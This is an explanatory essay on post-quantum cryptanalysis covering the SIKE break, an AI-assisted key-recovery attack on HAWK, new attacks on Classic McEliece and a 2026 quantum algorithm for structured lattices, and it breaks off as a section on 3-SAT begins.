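The schemes meant to replace RSA rely on their own hardness assumptions, and attackers have broken or weakened several of these schemes with ordinary computers. NIST chooses post-quantum standards through public competitions in which teams submit designs and other cryptographers spend years trying to break them. In 2022, two mathematicians broke SIKE, a method for setting up shared keys that had reached the fourth round of one competition. An AI model found a much faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, in 2026, after it had reached the third round of another competition.

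SIKE and HAWK are public-key schemes, not pseudorandom generators, so the values they make public have an exact mathematical relation to the secret. Experts studied that relation in each scheme for years without seeing how to exploit it.

### The extra points in SIKE

SIKE, like Dual_EC_DRBG, uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them. An isogeny is a map from one such curve to another that preserves addition. If P + Q = R on the first curve, the images of P, Q and R satisfy the same equation on the second. The degree of an isogeny is the number of points it sends to zero. Every curve that SIKE uses has a few isogenies of degree 2 and a few of degree 3, each leading to a neighbouring curve. The curves therefore form a network, and a chain of isogenies is a walk through it.

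In the smallest version of SIKE, Alice takes a secret walk of 216 steps of degree 2, and Bob takes one of 137 steps of degree 3. Both start from the same public curve E, and each publishes the curve where they finish. Bob has about 2^217 possible walks. The best general method of finding his walk searches from both ends until the searches meet, which takes around 2^108 steps.

To agree on a key, Alice repeats her walk from Bob's final curve and Bob repeats his from Alice's. Both arrive at the same curve, from which they compute the key. But the directions for Alice's walk refer to points on E, and she cannot tell which points on Bob's curve correspond to them. Bob therefore also publishes the extra points, which are the images of two particular points under his secret isogeny, and Alice does the same for him. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that these extra points made some variants of the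 scheme insecure, but his method did not work against SIKE's own parameters.

NIST's *Third Round Status Report* advanced SIKE to the fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it using a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997.

Kani had studied what happens when one glues two elliptic curves together. Pairs of points, one from each curve, form a surface, and gluing treats certain pairs as the same. The resulting surface usually comes from a single, more complicated curve, but in exceptional cases it splits into two elliptic curves again. Kani proved that this split happens exactly when the gluing matches a pair of isogenies whose degrees add up to the right number.

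Castryck and Decru used the exception to test guesses about Bob's walk. The attacker guesses the first few steps, which lead to some curve E′. If the guess is right, an isogeny of known degree 3^b leads from E′ to Bob's published curve. The attacker builds another isogeny, of degree 2^a − 3^b, from E′ to a new curve C, so that the two degrees add up to 2^a. The attacker then uses Bob's extra points to glue C to Bob's curve. The glued surface splits if the guess was right and almost certainly does not if it was wrong, and a computer can quickly check whether it splits.

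SIKE's extra points let the attacker check each step of the walk separately. After a successful test, the attacker guesses the next step and tests again. Each step has only three options, so a few hundred tests are enough to find the right walk among 2^217 possibilities.

Castryck and Decru's program recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. The attack takes polynomial time, so a larger version would have lasted only a little longer. It relied on a special property of SIKE's starting curve, but Damien Robert soon removed that requirement. The attack does not break every isogeny scheme. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that finding an isogeny between two curves is easy when no extra points are available. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*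 (2026) lists SQIsign, a signature scheme that uses isogenies but, unlike SIKE, publishes no such points.

The theorem used to break SIKE was 25 years old at the time and older than the scheme. Kani told his university that his problem "had nothing to do with cryptography", according to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*. One of SIKE's designers was surprised that more complicated curves could reveal anything about elliptic ones, although Kani said that studying elliptic curves this way had been his strategy since the 1980s. The reviewers had enough computing power all along, but they missed a result from a neighbouring branch of mathematics. A reasoner that knew the whole published literature would be much less likely to miss it.

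### The lattice isomorphism problem

HAWK, published in 2022, is based on lattices, which are grids of points. A basis of a lattice is a set of arrows whose whole-number combinations reach every point of the grid, and each lattice has infinitely many bases. Two lattices are isomorphic if a rotation or reflection carries one onto the other. *Beyond LWE* (2026) defines the lattice isomorphism problem as finding that rotation or reflection, given a basis of each lattice.

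The square grid in the plane has the obvious basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (2, 1) and (5, 3) also generate it. Suppose someone keeps the second basis secret and publishes only the squared lengths of its arrows, 5 and 34, and their inner product, 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13. These three numbers describe the grid without showing how it is turned. To recover the original axes, an attacker looks for combinations of length 1. Three times the first arrow minus the second has squared length

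9 × 5 − 6 × 13 + 34 = 1,

so it must lie along one of the axes.

This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions intended for use, has 1,024. The best known algorithms for finding a shortest arrow take time exponential in the number of dimensions. HAWK's secret key is a basis B, and its public key is the table Q of inner products. To sign a message, the owner converts it into a target point and uses B to find a nearby grid point. Anyone can use Q to check that the two points are close, but finding such a grid point without B is hard.

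### The symmetry that the model found

An arbitrary table of inner products in 1,024 dimensions would make a very large key, so the designers gave the lattice more structure. B is a two-by-two table of polynomials. Each polynomial has n coefficients, where n is 512 for HAWK-512, and the arithmetic treats x^n as −1.

Replacing x by −x leaves these rules unchanged, because n is even and (−x)^n is therefore still −1. Earlier attacks had relied on a different symmetry, which replaces x by 1/x. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used the first one. Let τ(B) be the secret table with x replaced by −x. The attack looks for

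V = B⁻¹ τ(B),

which records how the secret changes under the replacement.

An attacker cannot compute V directly without B, but can write down equations for it. Making the replacement twice changes nothing, so τ(V) is the inverse of V. The inverse of a two-by-two table with determinant 1 contains the same four entries, with two exchanged and the other two negated, so this condition is a set of linear equations. A second set of linear equations relates V to the public Q and τ(Q). The solutions to both sets form a new lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the original, and V is one of its shortest arrows.

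The new lattice also has a shape that lets an algorithm by the cryptographer Léo Ducas find V by searching for shortest arrows in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time. Further searches of at most the same size turn V into a key that signs as well as the original. For HAWK-512 this limit is 257 dimensions, whereas the designers had expected an attacker to need 452. The computation needed for a search doubles with every three or four added dimensions, so a search in 257 dimensions takes far less than one in 452.

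### What the attack costs

| Version | Before | After | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^62 | 2^38 | one search, by a simplified formula |
| HAWK-256 | 2^74 | 2^52 | one search, in logic gates |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | the whole attack, in logic gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | the whole attack, in logic gates |

Anthropic's announcement gives different figures for HAWK-256, saying that the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. The paper's table of work estimates does not include 2^64, and its 2^38 is the work for a single search, calculated with a formula that ignores much of the overhead. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out the mismatch and warns that press reports were copying the announcement. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, for example, reports that the model reduced the work by a factor of about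 67 million, or 2^26. The paper's two pairs of figures give factors of about 17 million and 4 million.

The figures for the two larger versions cover the whole attack and use the same gate count, but they rest on less favorable assumptions for the new attack than for the old one. For HAWK-512, the figure of 2^108 includes all of the roughly 2^22 searches that the proof allows, while the designers' 2^150 includes only 2^9. Using heuristic estimates like those of HAWK's designers, Straznickas and Weis put the new attack at about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. The HAWK-512 figure is close to the usual estimate for factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key.

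Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on two HAWK-256 keys. Recovering each key took a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores, and HAWK's official software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. HAWK-256 is a practice target for cryptanalysts, and nobody proposed deploying it. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512.

### How the agents worked

According to Anthropic, the researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Several agents running Claude Mythos Preview worked in a closed environment with published papers, Python and the mathematics program Sage. They read the literature, derived results, ran experiments and exchanged messages. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible,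 but a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack was effective.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. Another project used the same model, at a similar cost, to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES.

Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in emphasising how little help the agents had. But the paper's disclosure gives a similar account, in which most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted and the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the work. Anyone with a suitable server can check the attack itself by running the published code on a new HAWK-256 key.

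Published work had already come close to an attack on HAWK when the agents started. A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, had proved that anyone who knew a nontrivial symmetry of HAWK's lattice could recover keys in about the square root of the previous time. The proof left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. NIST's report on the second round then encouraged cryptographers to study the problem underlying HAWK in the particular number systems HAWK uses, which is where the symmetry turned out to be.

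Other researchers were also making progress. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) announced a polynomial-time attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. The attack depended on four unproved heuristics, and they later withdrew the running-time claim. An anonymous preprint of 17 July described a weaker attack than Anthropic's, with searches in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions. Hengyi Luo later posted the preprint to NIST's mailing list and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance.

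Specialists might well have found the symmetry without AI, perhaps within a year or two. The model made the work faster and let someone from outside the field do it. The case is weaker evidence about whether AI could find mathematics that people could not find at all, since every step combined or extended published human results. The attack on SIKE similarly connected existing results, and a superintelligence could presumably search for such connections across all of mathematics at once.

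### The withdrawal of HAWK

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and Thomas Pornin and others on the team reviewed it. Weis announced it on NIST's mailing list on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), from a company that sells cryptographic audits, reports that Daniel Apon, a cryptographer at the defence company Anduril, independently confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers, who had already had weeks to study the attack, withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, about 17 hours after the announcement.

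HAWK was still usable in principle, because the new attack takes exponential time and larger keys restore the lost security. By the heuristic estimate, breaking HAWK-1024 now takes about 2^147 operations, nearly as many as HAWK-512 was thought to require before the attack. Larger keys would not have saved SIKE, because they barely slow a polynomial-time attack.

Doubling the parameters would have removed HAWK's main attraction, its small keys and signatures. According to Qtonic Quantum Research Team, someone on the mailing list had already observed that a HAWK-1024 public key and signature together took up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44. NIST had already standardised that scheme, which relies on a different lattice problem, learning with errors. The designers also considered a larger table of polynomials, and concluded that either change would make HAWK uncompetitive.

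Another way to avoid the attack would be to use a different number system. The attack works only if the number system has a symmetry, other than the familiar x to 1/x, that undoes itself when applied twice. Straznickas and Weis prove that some number systems have no such symmetry, including those built from powers of a single odd prime. HAWK's designers chose one built from powers of two, which does. *Beyond LWE* therefore treats the result as an attack on HAWK's algebraic structure and not on the lattice isomorphism problem itself.

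The exponent might fall further even in HAWK's own number system. Straznickas and Weis tried to halve the search dimension again and failed, but they identified structure in the new lattice that their attack does not use. They left open whether a better algorithm could exploit it.

### McEliece after 48 years

Robert McEliece's 1978 public-key encryption scheme relies on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to data so that a receiver can repair damaged bits. The owner of the key picks a Goppa code, a type with a fast repair method, and publishes a scrambled description of it. To encrypt, a sender encodes a message and flips some of the bits. The owner can repair them, but to anyone else the code should look random, and nobody knows an efficient way to repair many errors in a random code.

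An attacker can try to repair the errors anyway, or look for traces of the Goppa code in the public key. For most of the scheme's history, the second approach was far slower at practical sizes. *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding*, a message to an online forum, attributes confidence in the scheme to the long public record of failed attacks. As late as June 2026, Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026) was responding to a suggested attack that would take 2^610 operations against the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme. That is far more than any version was designed to withstand.

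In August, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) presented a much faster test for the Goppa structure. The test distinguishes a McEliece public key from a random table of bits, just as the distinguisher D in the definition of a pseudorandom generator tells output from coin flips. For codes of length n, it takes n^(O(log n)) steps on an ordinary computer. This number is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

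The formula alone is not enough to estimate the running time at the sizes in use, because the constant in its exponent is hidden. For the smallest version of Classic McEliece, which has n = 3,488, the test would take about 2^138 steps if the constant were 1 and about 2^69 if it were 1/2. A distinguisher also does not reveal a key or decrypt a message. According to the forum message, which concerned an earlier and much slower distinguisher, the security analysis of Classic McEliece deliberately avoids assuming that public keys look random.

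Other cryptographers quickly tried to turn the test into a way of recovering keys. One proposal reconstructed the hidden code from the algebraic relations that the test uncovers, assuming that certain linear equations were independent. Apon, who had confirmed the HAWK result, objected in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (2026) that experiments on real Goppa codes contradicted this assumption. A revised proposal in October changed the method, and its author says that the objection no longer applies. It estimates that recovering a key takes between 2^90 and 2^101 bit operations, depending on the version of Classic McEliece and the software used, not counting memory access.

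A machine performing a billion billion bit operations a second would need about 40 years for the lower figure and 80,000 years for the higher one. Both figures are far below the intended strength of even the smallest version, which should be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) also estimates the cost of this kind of attack, conditional on the public tests uniquely identifying enough of the hidden values.

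AI has a documented role in a related line of attack. *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (Hemmert, 2026) broke several previously unsolved challenge keys, practice targets published by a research institute in Abu Dhabi. *HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) replaced the slowest part of Hemmert's method with much faster linear algebra. Saarinen told NIST's mailing list in July that this work was AI-assisted and had broken another challenge, but he did not specify in the published code which AI model he used.

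The distinguisher of Ghoshal and colleagues has therefore held up better than the first attempt to recover keys with it. Several solved challenges and tests on small random codes support the October estimate, but nobody can yet run the attack at full size. Classic McEliece may have lost most of its security margin, depending on whether the equations for its much larger codes behave as they do in those tests.

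## The 2026 quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves very large versions of hard lattice problems much faster than any earlier method. ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, both depend on such problems. Both are NIST standards, and most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, whereas HAWK never became a standard and few systems use McEliece's scheme. At the sizes in use, the new algorithm is far slower than the older attacks, which are themselves infeasible.

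The security of both standards depends on the learning with errors assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain noisy numbers from random ones. The output of a pseudorandom generator must be indistinguishable from random in the same sense, so an attack on this assumption also threatens any generator that relies on it.

### Noisy equations that look random

Oded Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE) in 2005. Someone picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes pairs (a, b), where a is a random list of the same length and

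b = a·s + e.

Here a·s means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, and e is a small random error. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed modulus q. With q = 17, the secret s = (4, 9) and errors of −1, 0 or 1, four pairs might look like this:

| a (public) | a·s | e | b (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 12 | +1 | 13 |
| (3, 5) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| (10, 6) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
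| (5, 11) | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Without the errors, the first two rows would be two equations in two unknowns, and school algebra would give the secret. Solving them with the published values 13 and 5 gives (6, 11), which is wrong. The third row shows this, because (6, 11) would give 7 there, too far from the published 9. An attacker could try all 289 possible secrets. With several hundred unknowns, trying every secret is hopeless, and so is algebra, because every step that combines equations also combines their errors.

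The decision form of the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell such pairs from pairs in which b is uniformly random. Telling them apart is about as hard as finding the secret. Suppose an attacker with a distinguisher wants to test whether the first entry of s is 4. The attacker adds a random number r to the first entry of a and 4r to b. If the guess is right, the result is another valid pair with the same error. If it is wrong, b shifts by a random amount unrelated to the new a and becomes uniformly random (as long as q is prime). The distinguisher's output therefore shows whether the guess is right, and the attacker can recover s one entry at a time.

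LWE gives a pseudorandom generator almost directly. The lists a are public, the seed consists of s and the errors, and the output is the values b. With 512 unknowns, q = 3,329 and errors from −3 to 3, each b contains about 11.7 bits, while its error uses about 2.8 bits of seed. A generator that outputs 2,000 values of b therefore stretches roughly 11,600 random bits to 23,400.

Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen used a related assumption in 2012 to build pseudorandom functions, which use a short secret key to turn any input into a random-looking output. Such a function must always give the same output for the same input, so they replaced the random error with rounding. Programmers rarely use either construction, because ciphers such as AES are much faster.

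A small extension of this method gives public-key encryption. To send one bit, a sender adds up some of the public pairs. Adding the first and third rows gives a = (0, 8) and b = 5. To send a 1, the sender also adds 8, about half of 17, to b, which makes b = 13. The receiver knows s, computes a·s = 4 and subtracts it from 13. The result, 9, is close to half of 17 and far from 0, so the bit is 1. ML-KEM uses a related but more efficient method.

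The values of a·s across all the rows, for every possible s, form a lattice once one adds the multiples of q. The published values b give a point close to one of the lattice points, and finding that lattice point reveals s. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of standard problems in every lattice, including the hardest ones. Cryptographers have no such link between random and hardest instances for NP problems in general, which is why Heuristica and Pessiland remain possible. Regev's theorem doesn't rule those worlds out, because the approximate lattice problems are probably not among the hardest in NP.

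The theorem is also asymptotic. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein describes a 2023 paper in which Joel Gärtner worked out a complete proof with real sizes. The proof needs far more than 10,000 dimensions, but ML-KEM has at most 1,024.

### What the structure saves

An LWE scheme with 512 unknowns and 512 equations needs a table of 262,144 random numbers. ML-KEM gets by with far fewer by using the polynomial arithmetic that HAWK uses, in which x^n counts as −1. If n is 2, the list (7, 2) becomes the polynomial 7 + 2x and the secret becomes 4 + 9x. Their product is

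(7 + 2x)(4 + 9x) = 28 + 71x + 18x² = 10 + 71x,

which leaves 10 + 3x modulo 17. One list of two numbers has produced two equations, with the rows (7, −2) and (2, 7). The second row is the first one shifted along with a change of sign. When n is 256, a single polynomial takes the place of a table of 65,536 numbers.

Ring-LWE uses one secret polynomial, and Module-LWE uses several. The number of coefficients in each polynomial is the degree, n, and the number of polynomials is the rank, k. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and offers k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives 512, 768 or 1,024 unknowns. The smallest version needs only a two-by-two table of polynomials, which contains 1,024 random numbers. Its public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM-640, an unstructured scheme with a similar security target.

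The structure also changes which lattices the hardness theorems cover. According to *Beyond LWE*, the theorems for Ring- and Module-LWE start from the hardest problems on structured lattices. A random instance may then be as hard as the hardest structured lattice of its kind, but that would not make it secure if every structured lattice is easy.

### Quantum attacks before November

Other researchers had been working toward a quantum attack on LWE through the dihedral coset problem and its variants, which Regev had connected to lattice problems. In these coset problems, the attacker receives qubits that encode a secret and has to recover it.

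The approach is easiest to follow when q is a power of two. Each qubit comes with a known random list y of n numbers and combines 0 and 1 with amplitudes of equal size, which can be drawn as arrows. The arrow for 1 is turned by (y·s)/q of a full circle relative to the arrow for 0. If every entry of y were 0 or q/2, the turn would be zero or half a circle, and a measurement would show whether the sum of the entries of s at the positions where y is q/2 is odd or even. Random lists almost never have this form, so the attacker has to produce lists that do.

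The attacker takes n + 1 qubits, which together hold 2^(n+1) strings of 0s and 1s. Each string selects some of the lists y, and the machine measures only whether each entry in the sum of the selected lists is odd or even. There are 2^n possible results, so on average two strings remain after the measurement. They act as a new qubit whose list is the difference between the two sums and therefore has only even entries. Repeating the step with these new qubits gives entries divisible by 4, then by 8, and eventually by q/2.

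Each stage uses up n + 1 qubits to make one. For n = 512 and q = 4,096 there are 11 stages, so producing one equation about s would take about 513^11, or 2^99, of the original qubits. When q is a fixed power of n, the total is quasipolynomial, like the running time of the new test for McEliece keys.

In *Cyclotomic Cosets* (September 2026), Boucher, Fouque and Shen extended a method of this type from powers of two to powers of any fixed prime. They stress that it does not by itself break standard LWE, because the known way of turning LWE pairs into such qubits produces only a limited number of approximate ones. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (November 2026) covers moduli that have only small prime factors. ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is prime.

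### Anthropic's four papers

Anthropic's main result applies to some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE themselves. The company shared it with several cryptographers on 16 November and released four papers two weeks later. According to MeriTalk, an internal Claude research model produced the findings. The main paper, whose title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices*, also covers low-rank module lattices over number systems where x^n = −1 and n is a power of two.

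The title became public a few hours early. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by guessing plausible ones with the help of two language models. The hash gave little protection because its input, like Debian's 15-bit seeds, was easy to guess.

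The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published its assessment on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time for degree n and rank k as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is an unspecified polynomial in k and the formula ignores further polynomial factors. For any fixed rank this is quasipolynomial in n. The group attributes the speedup to the algebraic structure that the standards use, but its statement does not set out the algorithm's steps.

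Anthropic published proofs of the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* reports that AI also helped write these proofs. The checker rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it, so AI's involvement matters less than it would for an ordinary proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statements match the papers' claims, and a correct proof of an asymptotic running time doesn't establish what resources the algorithm would need at n = 256.

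Earlier claims in this field are a good reason to want such checking. In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest arrow in any lattice, which would have been a far stronger result than Anthropic's. Chen withdrew the claim within about ten days, after a bug came to light (Aaronson 2024, *That IACR preprint*). Press coverage up to 4 December 2026 reports neither an error in Anthropic's algorithm nor a faster version, though a few days is a short time to find either.

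The other three papers mostly favour unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk, the four papers study how ordinary and quantum computers can solve lattice problems, show how solving one problem helps with another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Links between problems can strengthen the case for a scheme's security, since an attack on the scheme would also solve a problem that people have studied for longer. CIRG says that some of these findings put cryptography based on unstructured lattices on a firmer theoretical footing.

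Anthropic also told the group that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured schemes. The failed search deserves some weight because the same model found a new attack on structured lattices, but how much depends on the effort that went into it. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

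### From 2^64 to more than 2^1000

For n = 256, the size ML-KEM uses, the running-time formula gives 256^8 = 2^64 steps if every hidden factor is 1. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would finish in about 18 seconds.

The polynomial in k is one of the hidden factors. It sits in the exponent, where even a modest polynomial has an enormous effect. CIRG does not say which polynomial it is, but a few simple choices show how much depends on it:

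| If poly(k) were | Steps for k = 2 | Steps for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| k | 2^128 | 2^256 |
| k² | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| k³ | 2^512 | 2^4,096 |
| k⁴ | 2^1,024 | 2^16,384 |

A constant in front of the logarithm would multiply the exponent again. Polynomial factors outside the exponent, such as n³ = 2^24, matter much less.

CIRG's members used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. They concluded that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The hidden factors must therefore multiply the exponent of 64 by well over 15. At a billion billion operations a second, 2^1000 operations would take more than 10^275 years, so even a superintelligence with vastly more computing power could not run this version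 of the attack.

The algorithm can still be an asymptotic improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that an older attack on rank 2 takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16(log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack needs 2^128 steps and the new one 2^1,024. At n = 4,096, they need 2^2,048 and 2^2,304. By n = 8,192, the new attack needs fewer steps, 2^2,704 against 2^4,096, and the gap keeps growing as n increases. But neither attack is remotely feasible at any size where the new one is faster.

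ML-KEM and ML-DSA also scale in the way that least helps the attack, because their stronger versions raise k and leave n at 256, while the speedup applies as n grows. The stronger version of FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST also selected, instead doubles n from 512 to 1,024 and keeps the rank fixed, which raises (log₂ n)² only from 81 to 100. That does not make FN-DSA practical to attack, but doubling n adds much less security against this kind of algorithm than its designers would have expected.

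NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says that the attack needs at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, while Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* says it needs billions of reliable qubits. NPR probably misread CIRG's figure, which counts operations. A quantum computer can operate on the same qubits many times, so it can need far fewer qubits than operations.

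### Is the structure still safe to use?

Much of the early reaction held that nothing in use had become weaker. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), who works for the security company Trail of Bits, advises anyone who already uses ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now. Ryan thinks a hasty change of keys or software is more likely to expose data than the algorithm is. Anthropic tried to extend the attack to widely used systems and failed. It still considers both schemes among the strongest public-key algorithms available, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

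But Anthropic also said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. The official analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, had treated the structured problem as if it were ordinary LWE because the best known attacks did not use the structure. For large enough n, the best known quantum attack now does.

Aaronson was more worried. He wrote that the constants in such attacks "can be and very often are improved". He also recalled asking, when NIST chose its standards, why people would not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem. He said he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

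The history of quantum factoring supports his point about constants, but improvements of that size would not be enough here. Gidney cut the number of qubits for RSA-2048 by a factor of 20. Making the lattice attack 20 times faster would take about 4 off an exponent that is above 1,000. A practical attack needs a much smaller exponent, which requires a better dependence on k. Aaronson posted before the paper was out, but in a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he says that the effect on Ring- and Module-LWE may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank.

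Researchers sometimes find such improvements. Exploiting the symmetry in HAWK halved the dimension of the search and so reduced the exponent by dozens in a single step. Nobody has shown that the new algorithm's dependence on rank is necessary, so a superintelligence might find a version that works at k = 2, though it would still need a large quantum computer to run it.

Bernstein had questioned the safety of module structure on 30 June, five months before the papers. His example was Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data. It relies on ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank 1, and its standard version uses the same kind of polynomials as ML-KEM. A quantum computer could break it in polynomial time. Kyber's designers cited advances against rank 1 when they chose a higher rank in 2017, and Bernstein asked whether such advances would remain limited to rank 1.

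The line between Ring-LWE and Module-LWE was never sharp. *Beyond LWE* describes a proof by Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo that turns Module-LWE of rank k and modulus q into Ring-LWE with modulus q^k and more noise. An efficient attack on Ring-LWE that tolerated the extra noise would therefore break Module-LWE too. Bernstein also pointed to a February 2026 paper that claims to save a few bits in attacking ML-KEM at its real sizes by using the module structure. By his account, generic lattice attacks have also improved steadily. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking LWE in 256 dimensions would take about 2^150 operations, and many small improvements have since brought the figure far below that.

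Bernstein had worked on rival schemes in NIST's competition, and his post was part of a campaign against a proposal to use ML-KEM alone in web encryption. The November result nonetheless confirms his main concern, though only for large n, since a quantum algorithm exploited the structure even with rank above 1. At the sizes used in practice, the damage so far is the few bits from February.

The algorithm is a greater concern for systems that compute on encrypted data than for ML-KEM. These systems often use a single polynomial with tens of thousands of coefficients, so they combine the lowest rank with a large n. The Block reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for alternative foundations for such systems, at least as a backup.

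Someone who only wants a generator for secret choices can avoid the question by using an unstructured LWE generator with a table of a few hundred thousand numbers, or a generator that doesn't involve lattices. Designers of public-key schemes accept algebraic structure because users have to send each other keys, but a person with a private seed doesn't have to send anything.

### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

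CIRG recommends continuing the move away from RSA and elliptic curves, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. For the lattice standards, the group advises using the highest security level each application can support. Moving from k = 2 to k = 4 adds little overhead and, in the table above, at least doubles the exponent under every polynomial except the constant one.

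The group also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Two computers can set up one key with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together. An eavesdropper missing even one of the keys cannot compute the result. Bernstein favours this hybrid because it protects users against a classical attack on ML-KEM or an error in its software. It adds no protection against a quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm breaks the elliptic curve. To survive a quantum attack on structured lattices, a hybrid needs a post-quantum scheme that does not rely on them, such as FrodoKEM or Classic McEliece.

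NIST already has a signature standard, SLH-DSA, that depends only on hash functions and uses no lattices. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the new attack does not affect it. NIST's standards for setting up keys are less varied. CIRG strongly recommends that NIST prioritise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

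CIRG also advises building systems in which users can replace one algorithm quickly without rebuilding the rest. This works better for signatures than for encryption, since replacing ML-KEM in 2035 would not protect a message that someone recorded in 2026. A message that has to stay secret for decades needs the second scheme from the start.

Governments did not change course. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable, which calls for planning to be complete by 2028, the most important systems to be moved by 2031 and the rest by 2035. The NSA told operators of US national security systems that week to adopt post-quantum standards "immediately", according to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others had joined the NSA in urging a fast move.

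## The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The attacks on RSA, SIKE, HAWK and structured lattices each exploit a feature specific to one family of schemes, such as a hidden period or a symmetry. A fast algorithm for a problem called 3-SAT would not need such a weakness, because anyone can rewrite the search for a key or seed as a 3-SAT problem. On 26 October 2026, five weeks before Anthropic published its lattice papers, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT that most researchers had thought impossible. However, OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough for a computer to store.

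### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

An instance of 3-SAT is a formula made of conditions, called clauses, on variables that are each true or false. A clause names at most three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value. A small example with three clauses is

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Setting x and z to true and y to false satisfies every clause. Setting both x and y to true cannot work, because the second clause would then require z to be true and the third would require it to be false. Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula.

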